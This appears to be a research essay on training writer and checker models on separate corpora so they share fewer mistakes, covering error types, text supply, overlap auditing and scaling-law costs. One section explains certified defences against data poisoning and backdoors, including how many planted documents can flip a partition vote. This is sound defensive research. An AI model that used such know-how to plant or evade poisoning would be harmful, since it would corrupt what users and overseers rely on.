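The genre of the training text can change what a model is good at. In *Different Corpora, Different Skills?*, Vaira, Chavales and Nugues (2026) trained matched models on 10 million or 37 million words of either the 1911 *Encyclopaedia Britannica* or a mixture of dialogue, speech to children and simple encyclopedia articles. The models trained on the mixture did better in all 20 comparisons on a grammar test, while those trained on *Britannica* did better in 18 of 20 on a test of tracking objects, such as which box contains what after a series of moves. In the main comparison of small models at 10 million words, the mixture led by 7.6 percentage points on grammar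 and *Britannica* led by 19.6 on tracking. At 37 million words, those leads were 10.6 and 4.9 points.

So neither corpus was better on everything, which is desirable when one model writes and the other checks. But the tracking results varied a lot between training runs. Vaira and colleagues also compared total scores without checking whether the models failed on different questions. The vintage model talkie and its web-trained twin allow a similar comparison.

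Other evidence suggests that models learn in much the same way whatever the corpus. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) examined over 1,400 snapshots of models during training. The models ranged from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, used three architectures, and were each trained on one of two large English datasets. All went through the same phases, in which their predictions first followed how common each word is, then how often it comes after the previous word, then after the previous two words, and so on. Three simple quantities explained up to 98% of the variation in the probabilities that models gave to words: the word's frequency, how often it follows the preceding words, and how close its meaning is to the context.

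The two collections may still have led to different predictions. Michaelov and colleagues counted word sequences in the collection that each model had learned from, so two models could both follow the statistics of their own corpus and disagree wherever those statistics differ. In their results, the predictions of different architectures matched most closely, with a correlation of at least 0.93, when the models had read the same text in the same order. A shared way of learning could still cause shared mistakes, for example if models of every kind favour a common word where a rare one is correct.

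These experiments suggest that separating documents at random makes little difference once there is plenty of data, while separating data by kind makes more. The language experiments measured associations, skills and word probabilities, but none counted shared mistakes. The best direct evidence that different data produces different mistakes comes from image models.

### Do all capable models converge anyway?

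The Platonic representation hypothesis is a reason to doubt that training models on even different kinds of data would keep their representations different as they become more capable. Huh and colleagues compared 78 image models with various architectures, objectives and datasets. For each pair of models, they counted how many of the same images both treated as most similar to a given image. Models that were good at more tasks agreed more with one another. To compare image models with language models, the researchers gave one the picture and the other its caption. Agreement again rose with ability, although the two had learned from different kinds of data.

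Huh and colleagues suggest several pressures towards convergence. One is that each new task rules out some ways of representing the world, so a model that can do many tasks has fewer options left. Another is that if there is one best representation, a larger network is more likely to be able to reach it. Both pressures apply to any data that reflects the same world, so giving developers different documents would not remove them. Huh and colleagues accept that convergence is limited because different sources can contain different information. Touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour, and similarly, a model cannot learn about an event that its corpus never mentions.

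Critics have questioned how much networks' representations converge. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* reports that common measures give larger networks higher similarity scores just because they are larger. The paper corrects for this by comparing the real scores with those that arise by chance when the items being compared are repeatedly shuffled. After the correction, only agreement about which items are near neighbours clearly remained, not agreement about how far apart those neighbours are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that measures of neighbours and of overall layout also differ in what they compare, so the contrast between their results is hard to interpret.

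Shi and colleagues replied that the correction may have removed the trend towards a similar overall layout. Researchers often compare many layers of two networks and keep only the highest similarity score. Shi and colleagues showed that correcting this score can make such a trend disappear, so they consider the wider claim unsettled.

Whether similar representations lead to the same answers matters more for a checker, and the evidence suggests that they often don't. *Convergence Without Understanding* compared 16 language models on 800 problems using a similarity score with a maximum of 1. Representations were more similar between pairs of models that gave different answers (0.951) than between pairs that gave the same answer (0.906). Similarity averaged 0.875 before the point in the network where the researchers could first detect whether the model would be right, and fell to 0.274 after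 it.

In the same study, however, representations were more alike on problems that most of the models failed (0.897) than on those most solved (0.830), although mathematics showed the opposite pattern. The researchers attribute this to hard problems spreading the models' attention thinly over the whole input, which makes different networks behave alike. If that is right, different training data might not help much on the hardest problems.

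### Three kinds of shared error

Whether separate data helps depends on where a shared error comes from.

**Some errors come from particular documents.** The nonsense phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" began with the scans of two articles, and a model trained on neither the scans nor anything derived from them would have nowhere to learn it. Typing errors, invented diseases and false claims planted by an attacker are also errors of this kind, at least until other people repeat them.

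**Errors common in a culture's writing.** Many people believe that humans use only a tenth of their brains, and the claim appears on so many web pages that both halves of a randomly divided web would contain it. The tendency to overestimate the chance of technology events, which Spiro found in both models and human forecasters, may be another example. Only a corpus from people who do not share the mistaken belief would help. A corpus in a different language might not be enough, because popular myths are often translated.

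**Errors from hard problems or the learning method.** Some questions are difficult whatever data a model is trained on, because they need a long calculation or because nobody has written down the answer. Other mistakes come from how models learn, like the unnecessary patterns in the networks trained on artificial images. No way of splitting the data would remove these errors, though a different architecture or training method might.

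The table applies this to the ways two developers could separate their data. An entry under "removes" means the two models should no longer share the error, although one of them may still make it.

| What the developers keep separate | Shared errors it removes | Shared errors that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Those that appear in only one document | Those that other pages repeat or reword, and widespread beliefs |
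| Sources and sites | Those that appear on only one site | Those that have spread between sites, and widespread beliefs |
| Period, language or genre | Most errors from particular documents, and beliefs specific to one period, language or genre | Translated or quoted errors, and beliefs that both groups of writers hold |
| Models that write or grade training text | Those that a shared model added or let through | Those already in both sets of human writing |
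| People and firms behind post-training | Mistakes in shared examples, and shared standards for a good answer | Those learned in pretraining |

Errors from hard problems and from the learning method remain in every row.

Nobody knows how many of today's shared mistakes belong to each of these three kinds. If most come from widespread beliefs, deleting duplicate documents would cost little but barely help, and developers would need text from a different period or culture. If most come from hard problems, any separate corpus would be a poor investment.

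### A guarantee against a few bad documents

Separate data can guarantee some protection against errors from particular documents. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) proved that when models trained on separate data vote, up to a certain number of bad training items cannot change the result, whatever those items contain.

In their method, a fixed rule assigns each training item to one of several groups, called partitions, based only on the item itself. The developer trains one model on each partition and takes the models' most common answer as the final output.

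The proof is short. Adding a bad item changes only the partition that it lands in, so it can mislead only one model and change only one vote. Moving a vote from the winner to the runner-up narrows the gap between them by two. If the winner has *a* votes and the runner-up has *b*, then *r* bad items cannot change the result as long as:

2*r* < *a* − *b*

Removing a good item also affects just one partition. Altering an item counts as removing one and adding another, so it can affect two.

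Osmanovic Thunström's team invented the eye condition bixonimania. Suppose that nine models, each trained on a separate ninth of the web, vote on whether it is real, and that all nine would vote no without the four documents about it. In the worst case, the four documents land in four different partitions and each changes one model's vote to yes. The correct answer still wins five to four. This matches the formula, because 2 × 4 is less than 9.

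If one of the nine models were already wrong for another reason, the vote would start at eight to one. Three bad documents would narrow it to five to four, and a fourth could reverse the result.

The guarantee also covers backdoors, in which an attacker trains a model to misbehave when its input contains a secret signal. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the guarantee holds as long as the attacker has to tamper with the training data to create the backdoor.

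The number of bad items the vote can withstand varies greatly by task. On MNIST, a simple set of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could guarantee that more than 500 added training images would not change the result for at least half of the test images. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of small colour photographs, the same guarantee held against only nine added images. Splitting the data into more partitions adds votes, but each model then learns from less data and makes more mistakes, which narrows the gap between the winning answer and the runner-up.

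*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improves the guarantee by using each small partition to train several models. There may be little room for further gains. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), both methods come within a constant factor of the best possible protection if the conjecture is true and each model learns as efficiently as possible from its data.

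For language models, the main weakness is that the guarantee holds only up to a certain number of bad documents, and false claims are often copied into many documents. If twenty other pages repeated the claim about bixonimania, a random division would probably put at least one of them in most of the nine partitions, and the vote could go the wrong way. Assigning whole websites to partitions would help, because the limit would then apply to the number of bad websites, however many pages each one had. But the guarantee would still fail for a false belief repeated on thousands of sites.

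Two developers with disjoint corpora would have a very small version of this protection. One bad document could mislead the writer or the checker, but not both. If the two models disagreed, there would be no majority, so a person or a third model would have to decide which was right. The models' training would also have to be separate in every other way. If the writer learned a false claim from a bad document and then produced synthetic data for the checker's corpus, that document could mislead them both.

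## Is there enough text for developers to divide?

Five developers could probably each train on a separate corpus of several trillion tokens, which is enough for a capable model but less than the largest developers now use. Whether each could have 20 or 30 trillion depends on how much of the web is worth training on, and estimates differ more than tenfold. Mathematics, code and scientific writing would run short well before ordinary web pages did.

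### Estimates of the stock

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate of the stock of public text written by people. The estimate is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion.

Villalobos and colleagues started with the indexed web, meaning the pages that search engines list. They estimated that Google's index holds about 250 billion pages, that an average page has 7,000 bytes of plain text, and that a token takes up about four bytes. These figures give roughly 440 trillion tokens. After allowing for uncertainty in the figures, they arrived at a middle estimate of 510 trillion. They then lowered this to account for low-quality text and raised it because models can train on the same text more than once.

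The reduction is large because much web text does little to improve a model. From experiments in which researchers filtered out the worst pages, Villalobos and colleagues concluded that 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text is usable.

Repetition raises the figure because a model can learn more from a second or third epoch (a full pass through the corpus), though each pass adds less than the one before. Earlier research suggested that repetition could make a corpus equivalent to at most 3 to 15 times its size in fresh text. Villalobos and colleagues thought that reaching the top of that range would take far more passes than developers usually make, so they used a factor of two to five. For example, if a fifth of the 510 trillion tokens were usable and repetition tripled their effect, the stock would be equivalent to about 306 trillion fresh tokens.

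The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by international experts, gives a much lower figure of about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text on the public internet. Villalobos and colleagues reached the same figure in 2022 by assuming that good training text was about half web pages and half curated material such as books and scientific papers. Later experiments showed that models trained on carefully filtered web pages can outperform those trained on curated text. Villalobos and colleagues then raised their estimate fivefold, before any allowance for repetition, because the web contains much more text than the curated sources.

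Several developers train on more than 10 trillion tokens. *Kimi K2* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot, reports 15.5 trillion. Zhipu AI trained GLM-5 on 28.5 trillion, DeepSeek trained its larger V4 model on 33 trillion, and Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion. But these totals can include repeated text and text written by models, so they don't show how much distinct human writing each developer had.

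The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, gives the most detailed recent account of what survives filtering. Reflection began with 245 billion pages from Common Crawl and other collections, and had 97 billion documents left after removing exact copies. The table follows the text from that point, leaving out languages other than English, which Reflection processed separately.

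| Stage | Trillions of tokens left |
|---|---|
| Exact copies removed | 111.0 |
| Near-copies removed | 52.7 |
| Pages that fail simple rules, such as minimum length, removed | 19.5 |
| Pages that a quality-scoring model rates poorly removed | 9.7 |

The final 9.7 trillion tokens are 18% of the text after near-copies are removed, which is within the range that Villalobos and colleagues assumed, but only 9% of the text with near-copies included. The estimate of 510 trillion tokens for the indexed web probably includes many near-copies, because it multiplies the number of pages by their average length. A 9% yield from 510 trillion is about 45 trillion distinct tokens. That may be too high, since Reflection took only a high-value part of Common Crawl and the rest of the web may be worse.

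Reflection's finished corpus, including source code, PDFs and text in other languages, had 13.7 trillion distinct tokens. Reflection repeated some of them to make a training run of 23.8 trillion tokens. The 13.7 trillion figure depends on how strictly one developer chose to filter, so it does not measure all the text that exists. Without the last filter, Reflection would have kept twice as much English web text.

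### Shares for five developers

Developers can only divide distinct text, and repeating a document does not add any. The estimate of 300 trillion tokens counts repeated use of the same text. Dividing it by the factor of two to five to remove the repetition leaves 60 to 150 trillion distinct tokens, or 12 to 30 trillion for each of five developers. The table shows the same calculation for the other estimates.

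| Basis | Distinct text (trillions of tokens) | Share for each of five developers |
|---|---|---|
| Villalobos and colleagues, main estimate | 60–150 | 12–30 |
| Villalobos and colleagues, bottom of their range | 20–50 | 4–10 |
| Reflection's 9% yield, applied to the indexed web | 45 | 9 |
| Reflection's finished corpus | 13.7 | 2.7 |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 10 | 2 |

A share of 9 or 10 trillion tokens would be small for a frontier developer, but other companies have trained models on about that much. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), from the South Korean company SK Telecom, describes a model trained on about 8.2 trillion. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes another Korean model, whose developers cut a pool of 20 trillion tokens to a mixture of 10 trillion. They report that the model competes with the strongest open-weight models of similar size on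 English tests. A developer could also repeat its share. Reflection went through its corpus 1.7 times on average, and doing the same with 9 trillion tokens would make a training run as long as Kimi K2's.

But the Korean developers could pick the best text from everything available to them, while a developer with a fifth of the stock would have only that fifth to choose from. The even shares in the table don't show how scarce some of the best text is. Only 0.3 trillion of Reflection's 9.7 trillion filtered tokens came from pages about mathematics, so five developers would get about 60 billion each.

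Code is less scarce, but Reflection already repeats it. Its training run included 8.4 trillion tokens of code, drawn from 3.6 trillion distinct tokens, so it went through the code about 2.3 times. A developer with a fifth of that code would have to go through it nearly 12 times to train on the same amount. By then, each further pass would teach the model much less than new code.

Other sources are small but have no real substitute. Developers without English Wikipedia would be left with smaller or older encyclopedias. Research papers are hard to divide because the details of a typical experiment appear only in one paper and perhaps a few that cite it, although every developer would still have the best-known results, which textbooks and reviews repeat. Separating the corpora would therefore remove shared knowledge along with shared mistakes. A model that had read a fifth of the papers on a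 disease would be a poor judge of claims based on the rest, and a model that had never seen the manual for a piece of software would struggle to tell whether a program uses it correctly.

### Ways to divide the text

The methods that produce equal shares most easily are also the ones that do least to separate mistakes.

A program could assign each document to a developer at random by a fixed rule, giving every share the same mixture of subjects and about the same quality. The developers would first have to group near-copies and assign each group to a single developer. Otherwise, versions of many documents would end up in more than one share, since near-copies made up more than half of the English text that remained after Reflection removed exact copies. Even a perfect random division would probably leave most popular misconceptions in every share.

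Assigning whole websites to developers keeps each site's authors and editors in one share, so fewer of their mistakes reach more than one developer. The shares can still be roughly equal in size, but their content would differ because one developer would get Wikipedia and another the largest archive of public code. Developers could balance this by trading, for example one giant site for thousands of small ones, but they would have to agree on what each is worth.

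Developers could divide text by date, with one training only on older text and another only on newer text. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) reports that Common Crawl holds over 300 billion pages and adds three to five billion a month. Recent text is therefore plentiful, though Common Crawl had probably copied many of those added pages before. The first developer would lack recent science, law and software, and the second would have more pages written by AI. They would also need to know when each text was written, because a page collected in 2026 may reproduce an article from 1996.

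Almost all pre-internet text that developers can freely use comes from books and newspapers old enough to be out of copyright. *Common Corpus* (2025) assembled collections of these totaling about 840 billion tokens, more than half of them in English. Dividing text into pre-internet and later material separates it fairly cleanly, but the older portion is tiny.

Developers could divide text by language. Reflection's corpus has 5.5 trillion distinct tokens from general English web pages and 1.7 trillion from web pages in all other languages. Long documents are more evenly balanced between English and other languages. FinePDFs, a public collection of text from PDFs, has about 1.2 trillion tokens in its English part and nearly 1.4 trillion in 18 other parts combined. But a developer limited to other languages would have to combine many of them, each with much less text than English.

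Developers could divide text by licence, with one using only text that is out of copyright or that its owners have licensed for anyone to use. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) presents eight terabytes of such text, about two trillion tokens at four bytes each, and models trained on it. The other developers would have to stop using that text, which includes Wikipedia and a lot of public code. They have little reason to do so, because it carries the least legal risk.

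Developers could divide data by medium, with one taking web pages and another taking PDFs, books and transcripts of speech. These differ in style, length and authorship, so models trained on them might share few mistakes. *Counting Documents Is Not Counting Text* (Foppiano, 2026) reports that one open collection has about 4.3 trillion tokens of text from PDFs. Images and video could add more. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the web's videos are equivalent to 1,350 trillion tokens, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that a frame of video contains less meaning than a paragraph of text.

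### Text that rivals may not have

A developer could avoid negotiating a division if it found enough good text that its rivals lack.

Scanned books are an obvious source of text. *Institutional Books 1.0* (2025) describes 983,004 out-of-copyright volumes from Harvard's library, with 242 billion tokens. Harvard has released them publicly, so they no longer give any developer an advantage. They average about 246,000 tokens each, so a developer would need about 40 million similar volumes to reach 10 trillion tokens. Very few organisations could scan that many, and most books printed in the last century are still in copyright.

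Long PDFs are easier to get. Common Crawl saves only the beginning of a large file. Until March 2025 it saved at most one mebibyte (about a million bytes), which is plenty for a web page but not for a long report with pictures. Foppiano, who works for the foundation that runs Common Crawl, compared the saved versions of 7.9 million PDFs from a 2021 crawl with complete copies. The limit had cut short 23% of the documents, but those documents held 63% of the text.

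Programs could not recover most of that text from the fragments. A PDF keeps the index to its contents at the end, so a program often cannot read a file whose end is missing. One widely used program recovered 11.4% of the text in the shortened documents, and another recovered 1.4%. Common Crawl has since raised its limit to five mebibytes. Foppiano calculated that the new limit would still cut short 6% of the same PDFs, and that this 6% holds 30% of the text.

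A developer who downloads the complete files therefore gets long documents that are missing from corpora built on Common Crawl alone. However, FinePDFs has already fetched complete copies of 53.5% of the shortened files and published text from them. Some of the others may have disappeared from the web, so a developer who saved them years ago could have documents that no rival can now obtain.

Exclusive licences would keep developers' training data separate by contract. They may become more valuable as more sites refuse to let developers copy their pages for free. *The Common Pile v0.1* cites evidence that the number of websites blocking AI crawlers rose sharply in mid-2023. But a publisher usually earns more by licensing the same archive to several developers. Reddit, for instance, agreed in 2024 to supply its posts to both Google and OpenAI. A developer who wanted sole use would have to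 pay enough to cover the lost sales, and rivals might already have trained on older copies.

By far the largest untapped source of text is private. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold on the order of 1,000 trillion tokens. They doubt that developers will use much of it, because using it would violate people's privacy, the quality is probably low, and the text is split between competing companies. The split is an advantage for disjoint training, since no rival could get the same messages. Privacy and quality would still be problems, and casual conversation would poorly prepare a model to check scientific or legal work.

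Company records might be better training data. *Rethinking AI data from scraping to sustainable and ethical data sharing*, published on the OECD's AI site, says that organisations' private databases hold more data than the public web. A bank's internal reports or an engineering firm's fault records would contain knowledge that public pages lack. But each collection covers a narrow field, and the developer would need an agreement with every owner.

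A developer could also pay people to write. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce about 70 trillion words in a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. At that rate, a corpus of 10 trillion tokens would take more than a million people a year of work and cost tens of billions of dollars. The writers would bring their own misconceptions and have to avoid copying from the web or asking a chatbot. Paid writing makes more sense for a small set of expert explanations than for a whole corpus.

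### Who would give up shared text?

Each developer would prefer that its rivals give up data. A company that gives up a good source ends up with a weaker model, and customers who compare models one at a time will notice. The benefit of disjoint data goes to anyone who uses two models together, including customers who pay a rival for one of them.

Developers also have a lot invested in their existing corpora, which some reuse for new models. DeepSeek built V4's corpus on top of the one for its previous model, and much of A.X K2's data is largely unchanged from its predecessor's. Under a division, such companies would have to discard text they have already collected and cleaned. Existing models would still have learned from that text, so only new models trained from scratch would be separate.

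One company also cannot create the separation alone by choosing its sources carefully. If the other four keep using the whole public web, the fifth has to avoid all of it and is left with private text, unreleased scans and whatever it can commission. An agreement to reserve some text for checkers would be less demanding than a five-way division. By the main estimate, splitting the stock between a pool for writers and a pool for checkers would leave 30 to 75 trillion tokens in each. Every developer could keep its rights to the writers' pool, but all of them would have to leave the checkers' pool alone.

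A company that needs to check its own models may have the best reason to try this. It could train both the writer and the checker, divide its corpus without negotiating, and keep the benefit of catching more mistakes. It would also know exactly which text each model was trained on. But it would have to pay for a second training run, and if it really divided the text, the writer would be weaker.

A government or research institute might also pay for a separate checker, since it has no chatbot to sell and could justify the cost by the errors caught across many companies' models. Some institutions could contribute their own archives, but commercial developers would have to exclude those archives from their training data and prove that they had done so.

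### How could developers establish their overlap?

Rivals that keep their corpora secret could still learn something about how much they share, but every method has gaps.

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe to publish a summary of the content they trained on. Under the European Commission's template, they name the main public datasets they used and list the web domains that supplied the most text, usually the top tenth by volume. If the same dataset appears in two companies' summaries, readers can see that their training data overlaps.

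The summaries are much less useful for showing that two corpora are separate. Two developers may have taken different pages from the same domain, or the same pages from thousands of small domains that neither has to list. Developers need only describe private sources in general terms. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about pretraining, uses a stricter standard for whether outsiders could reproduce a dataset. The standard requires a list of all data that is public or obtainable from third parties, with details of where to get it. Outsiders could use such lists to rebuild most of each corpus and measure the overlap.

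*What Carries Forward?* also considers whether any third party has direct access to the data. An auditor with that access could measure overlap without publishing either corpus, by drawing documents at random from one developer's corpus and searching for each in the other's. If 2,000 of 10,000 turned up, the overlap would be about 20%, with a margin of error of less than one percentage point. If none did, the auditor could be 95% confident that the true overlap was below 0.03%. In a corpus of 10 billion documents, that still allows for up to three million shared ones.

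The auditor would have to count text as well as documents. In the PDFs that Foppiano studied, documents of more than 50 pages made up 5% of the files but 54% of the text. If two developers shared only those long documents, an auditor who counted only documents would report an overlap of 5%, even though more than half of the text was the same. The auditor would also depend on each developer to provide its whole corpus, including any text it bought or generated late in training.

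Two developers unwilling to let an auditor inspect their data could compare hashes instead. A hash is a short code calculated from a piece of text. The same text always gives the same code, and nobody can work out the text from the code. Each developer would hash every document, and the two would count the codes they have in common.

The two developers would need to compare only a sample of their codes. If both kept only the codes ending in four zeros, each would keep about one in 10,000, and any shared document in one sample would also be in the other. The sample from a corpus of 10 billion documents would contain about a million codes.

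But hashing whole documents misses near-copies, because changing a single comma changes the code. Two developers can get different codes from the same web page if their software removes menus and advertisements differently. After Reflection used hashes to delete exact copies, near-copies still made up more than half of the remaining English text. The usual remedy is to hash short overlapping runs of words and treat two documents as copies if they share enough codes. This catches copies with small edits, but it takes more computing and sometimes flags documents that share only a standard legal notice.

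Sharing hashes can also reveal which public pages a developer used, because a rival could hash every page in Common Crawl and look for matches in the developer's list. A cryptographic technique called private set intersection can prevent this by letting two developers count the hashes they share without seeing each other's lists, but it cannot show that the lists are accurate. A developer could publish a hash of its full list before training so that any later change to the list would be detectable. Outsiders would still have to trust that it trained on those documents and no others.

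None of these methods would reliably detect a false claim that appears in one corpus and is reworded or translated in the other, so the developers would also need to compare their models' mistakes directly.

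## How much capability would a restricted corpus cost?

Training on a fifth of the usual text would probably reduce a large model's general ability only slightly, as long as training repeated that text several times. Dividing the web at random mainly reduces the number of tokens, but dividing it by licence, period or language also removes whole kinds of text. That could reduce ability more, because further passes over the remaining pages cannot replace what only the missing pages contain.

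### The cost of fewer tokens

Researchers usually use loss to measure how well a model predicts text, with a lower loss meaning better prediction. They give the model text it was not trained on, note the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, and average the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69.

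A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of its training data. The best-known one comes from a 2022 paper by Hoffmann and colleagues, and people call it the Chinchilla law after a model they trained:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that researchers estimate from many training runs:

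- E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict exactly what a writer will put next.
- A/N^a is the loss from having a model of limited size. It shrinks as N grows, and the exponent a sets how fast.
- B/D^b is the loss from having limited data, and b plays the same role for D.

The original constants fit the data poorly, partly because Hoffmann and colleagues' fitting software stopped too early. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the results of 240 training runs from the positions and colours of points on a published chart, then fitted the formula again:

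L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Suppose a developer trains a model with 1 trillion parameters on either 30 trillion tokens, about as many as the largest developers use, or a restricted corpus a fifth that size. In both cases the model reads each token once.

| Part of the loss | 30 trillion tokens | 6 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Unavoidable | 1.8172 | 1.8172 |
| From limited model size | 0.0323 | 0.0323 |
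| From limited data | 0.0245 | 0.0442 |
| Total | 1.8740 | 1.8937 |

The smaller corpus adds about 0.02 to the loss, which lowers the probability that the model typically gives to the correct next token from 15.4% to 15.1%. The increase is small relative to the total loss, but most of that total is unavoidable, and the part that better training could remove grows by about a third. The formula does not predict how many more mistakes the model would make as a checker.

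The estimated penalty depends heavily on the constants. It rises from 0.02 to 0.035 with Hoffmann and colleagues' original constants, and falls to 0.009 with constants from more recent training runs on filtered web pages (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, 2026).

All of these figures are also extrapolations. Hoffmann and colleagues' largest models had a little over 16 billion parameters and their longest runs used 500 billion tokens, so the example is about 60 times larger on both. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that differences in training setup and curve fitting can lead to significantly different conclusions. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) is more reassuring, but it confirms only the law's balance between model size and data. That balance could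 be right even if the formula is wrong about a difference of 0.02 far outside the range of the experiments. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different formula that mostly predicts better beyond the runs used to fit it. For the predictions furthest from those runs, its error was about a sixth of the Chinchilla law's in one test but almost the same in another.

### Reading the same text several times

A developer with 6 trillion tokens could train on them more than once. Five passes would take as much computing as one pass over 30 trillion tokens, but the benefit of the extra passes depends on how much the model learns from repeated text.

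*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of repeating training data, using about 400 models. One model with 8.7 billion parameters made four passes over 44 billion tokens, and another of the same size made one pass over 178 billion. The first model's loss was only 0.5% higher. Across the experiments, training for up to about four passes over the same data made no significant difference to scores on language tasks.

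They then fitted a formula for how many fresh tokens a repeated corpus is worth:

effective tokens = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a constant that sets how quickly repetition loses its value. They estimated R* at 15.39. For five passes over 6 trillion tokens, R is 4, and the calculation goes as follows:

1. R/R* is 4 / 15.39, or 0.26, and e^(−0.26) is 0.771.
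2. The four extra passes are worth 15.39 × (1 − 0.771), or about 3.52 passes over fresh text.
3. With the first pass, that makes 4.52 × 6 trillion, or about 27 trillion effective tokens.

Using 27 trillion tokens instead of 30 trillion in Besiroglu and colleagues' formula raises the loss by only about 0.001, so repetition removes about 95% of the penalty. Muennighoff and colleagues also found that parameters lose value when a model is very large for its data. Including that effect raises the remaining penalty, but only to about 0.0025.

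Later work casts doubt on this result. The formula assumes that extra passes can become useless but never harmful, and Muennighoff and colleagues left out runs in which the loss rose when fitting it. In practice, a model that reads the same text too often overfits, meaning that it memorises details of that text at the expense of patterns that apply elsewhere. Lovelace and colleagues trained hundreds of models with up to 1 billion parameters and found that larger models overfit sooner. They kept the Chinchilla law, counted repeated tokens as if they were fresh, and added a penalty for overfitting. The simplest version is:

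penalty = P × R × N/U

They estimated the constant P at 0.023. In the example, R is 4 and N/U is 1/6, so the penalty is about 0.015. Repetition would then recover only about a fifth of the loss from having less text. If the rest of the formula uses Lovelace and colleagues' own constants instead of those of Besiroglu and colleagues, five passes are slightly worse than one.

The developer could reduce overfitting with stronger weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks a model's parameters slightly at each training step so that the model relies less on memorised details. Lovelace and colleagues found that weight decay ten times stronger than usual cut P by about 70%, though it worsened models trained on their data only once.

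The table shows how much the estimates differ for the same example. Each figure is the extra loss from five passes over 6 trillion tokens instead of one pass over 30 trillion fresh ones.

| Formula for repetition | Extra loss |
|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues, repeated data only | 0.001 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues, with the effect of excess parameters | 0.0025 |
| Lovelace and colleagues, simplest version | 0.015 |
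| The same, with strong weight decay | 0.005 |
| Lovelace and colleagues, most detailed version | 0.55 |
| The same, with strong weight decay | 0.0006 |

The most detailed version fitted Lovelace and colleagues' experiments best, but at this scale it predicts either a severe penalty or almost none, depending on the weight decay. Its constants come from models at least a thousand times smaller than the one in the example, and extrapolating that far greatly magnifies small errors in an exponent. Lovelace and colleagues say they cannot confirm that their exponents hold at the frontier.

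Most of these experiments also used dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many frontier models use only some of their parameters for each token, and nobody has shown whether the penalty should be calculated from that number or from the total. DeepSeek's larger V4 model uses 49 billion parameters per token, and the simplest version of the penalty would be below 0.001 with that number.

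In the experiments with the largest models, about four passes did little harm, though this result is most likely to fail for a model that is very large for its corpus. A penalty of 0.001 to 0.015 therefore seems plausible for five passes, and a developer could find where it falls in that range by training a few medium-sized models first.

### Training methods for scarce text

Until recently, developers had little reason to look for ways to train better models on the same text, because they could usually collect more. But computing power is growing much faster than the web, so several groups now study how to train when text is scarce and computing is plentiful. A developer with a restricted corpus would already be in that position.

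In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) tested how low they could get the loss with only 200 million tokens of web text but no limit on computing. With ordinary methods, the loss eventually rose if they made the model larger or trained it for more passes over the text. When they increased weight decay, up to about 30 times the usual strength for their largest models, the loss kept falling as models grew. They also trained an ensemble, which is several models trained on the same text whose predictions are averaged. The ensemble predicted better than one large model because each model starts from different random values and learns somewhat different patterns.

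They estimate that ordinary methods would need 5.17 times as much text to match the best loss these changes could achieve with an unlimited number of models, each of unlimited size. The best ensemble they trained, of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, matched ordinary methods given 3.75 times as much text, and their best single model matched them given 2.09 times as much. The advantage held in experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens.

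An advantage of 5.17 would make 6 trillion tokens as useful as 31 trillion, almost exactly offsetting a fivefold cut. But this would take an unrealistic amount of computing. Kim, Kotha and colleagues' largest models had seven parameters for every token of text. At that ratio, a corpus of 6 trillion tokens would need a model with 42 trillion parameters, and the ensemble would need five of them. A frontier developer could realistically train only a much smaller version, with a smaller benefit. Its rivals could also use stronger weight decay and ensembles on their larger corpora, so the gap might not close.

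Running an ensemble also takes a lot of compute, because every model in it has to process every question. Distillation can reduce the compute needed. Kim, Kotha and colleagues trained a single 300-million-parameter model partly on text written by an ensemble of eight models of the same size, and it kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement. All eight had learned from the same 200 million tokens, so this kind of distillation would not bring in any of a rival's data.

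These methods may be most useful for subjects where text is scarce. In another experiment, Kim, Kotha and colleagues further trained an existing 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics. An ensemble of eight such models, trained on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests. A single model trained on all 73 billion tokens in the collection averaged 39.2%. The comparison somewhat favors the ensemble, because the researchers had also improved other training settings. Still, it suggests that the 60 billion tokens of mathematical web pages that each of five developers might get could produce better models than standard training on that much text would.

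In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) had the model predict the next token twice at each training step, once from the complete text and once from a copy with random tokens hidden. This made the model rely less on memorising exact passages and more on patterns that worked without them. The method lowered the loss of models with between 72 million and 1.4 billion parameters, even with strong weight decay. With 200 to 400 million tokens, the improvement was equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much distinct text, though each step took more computation.

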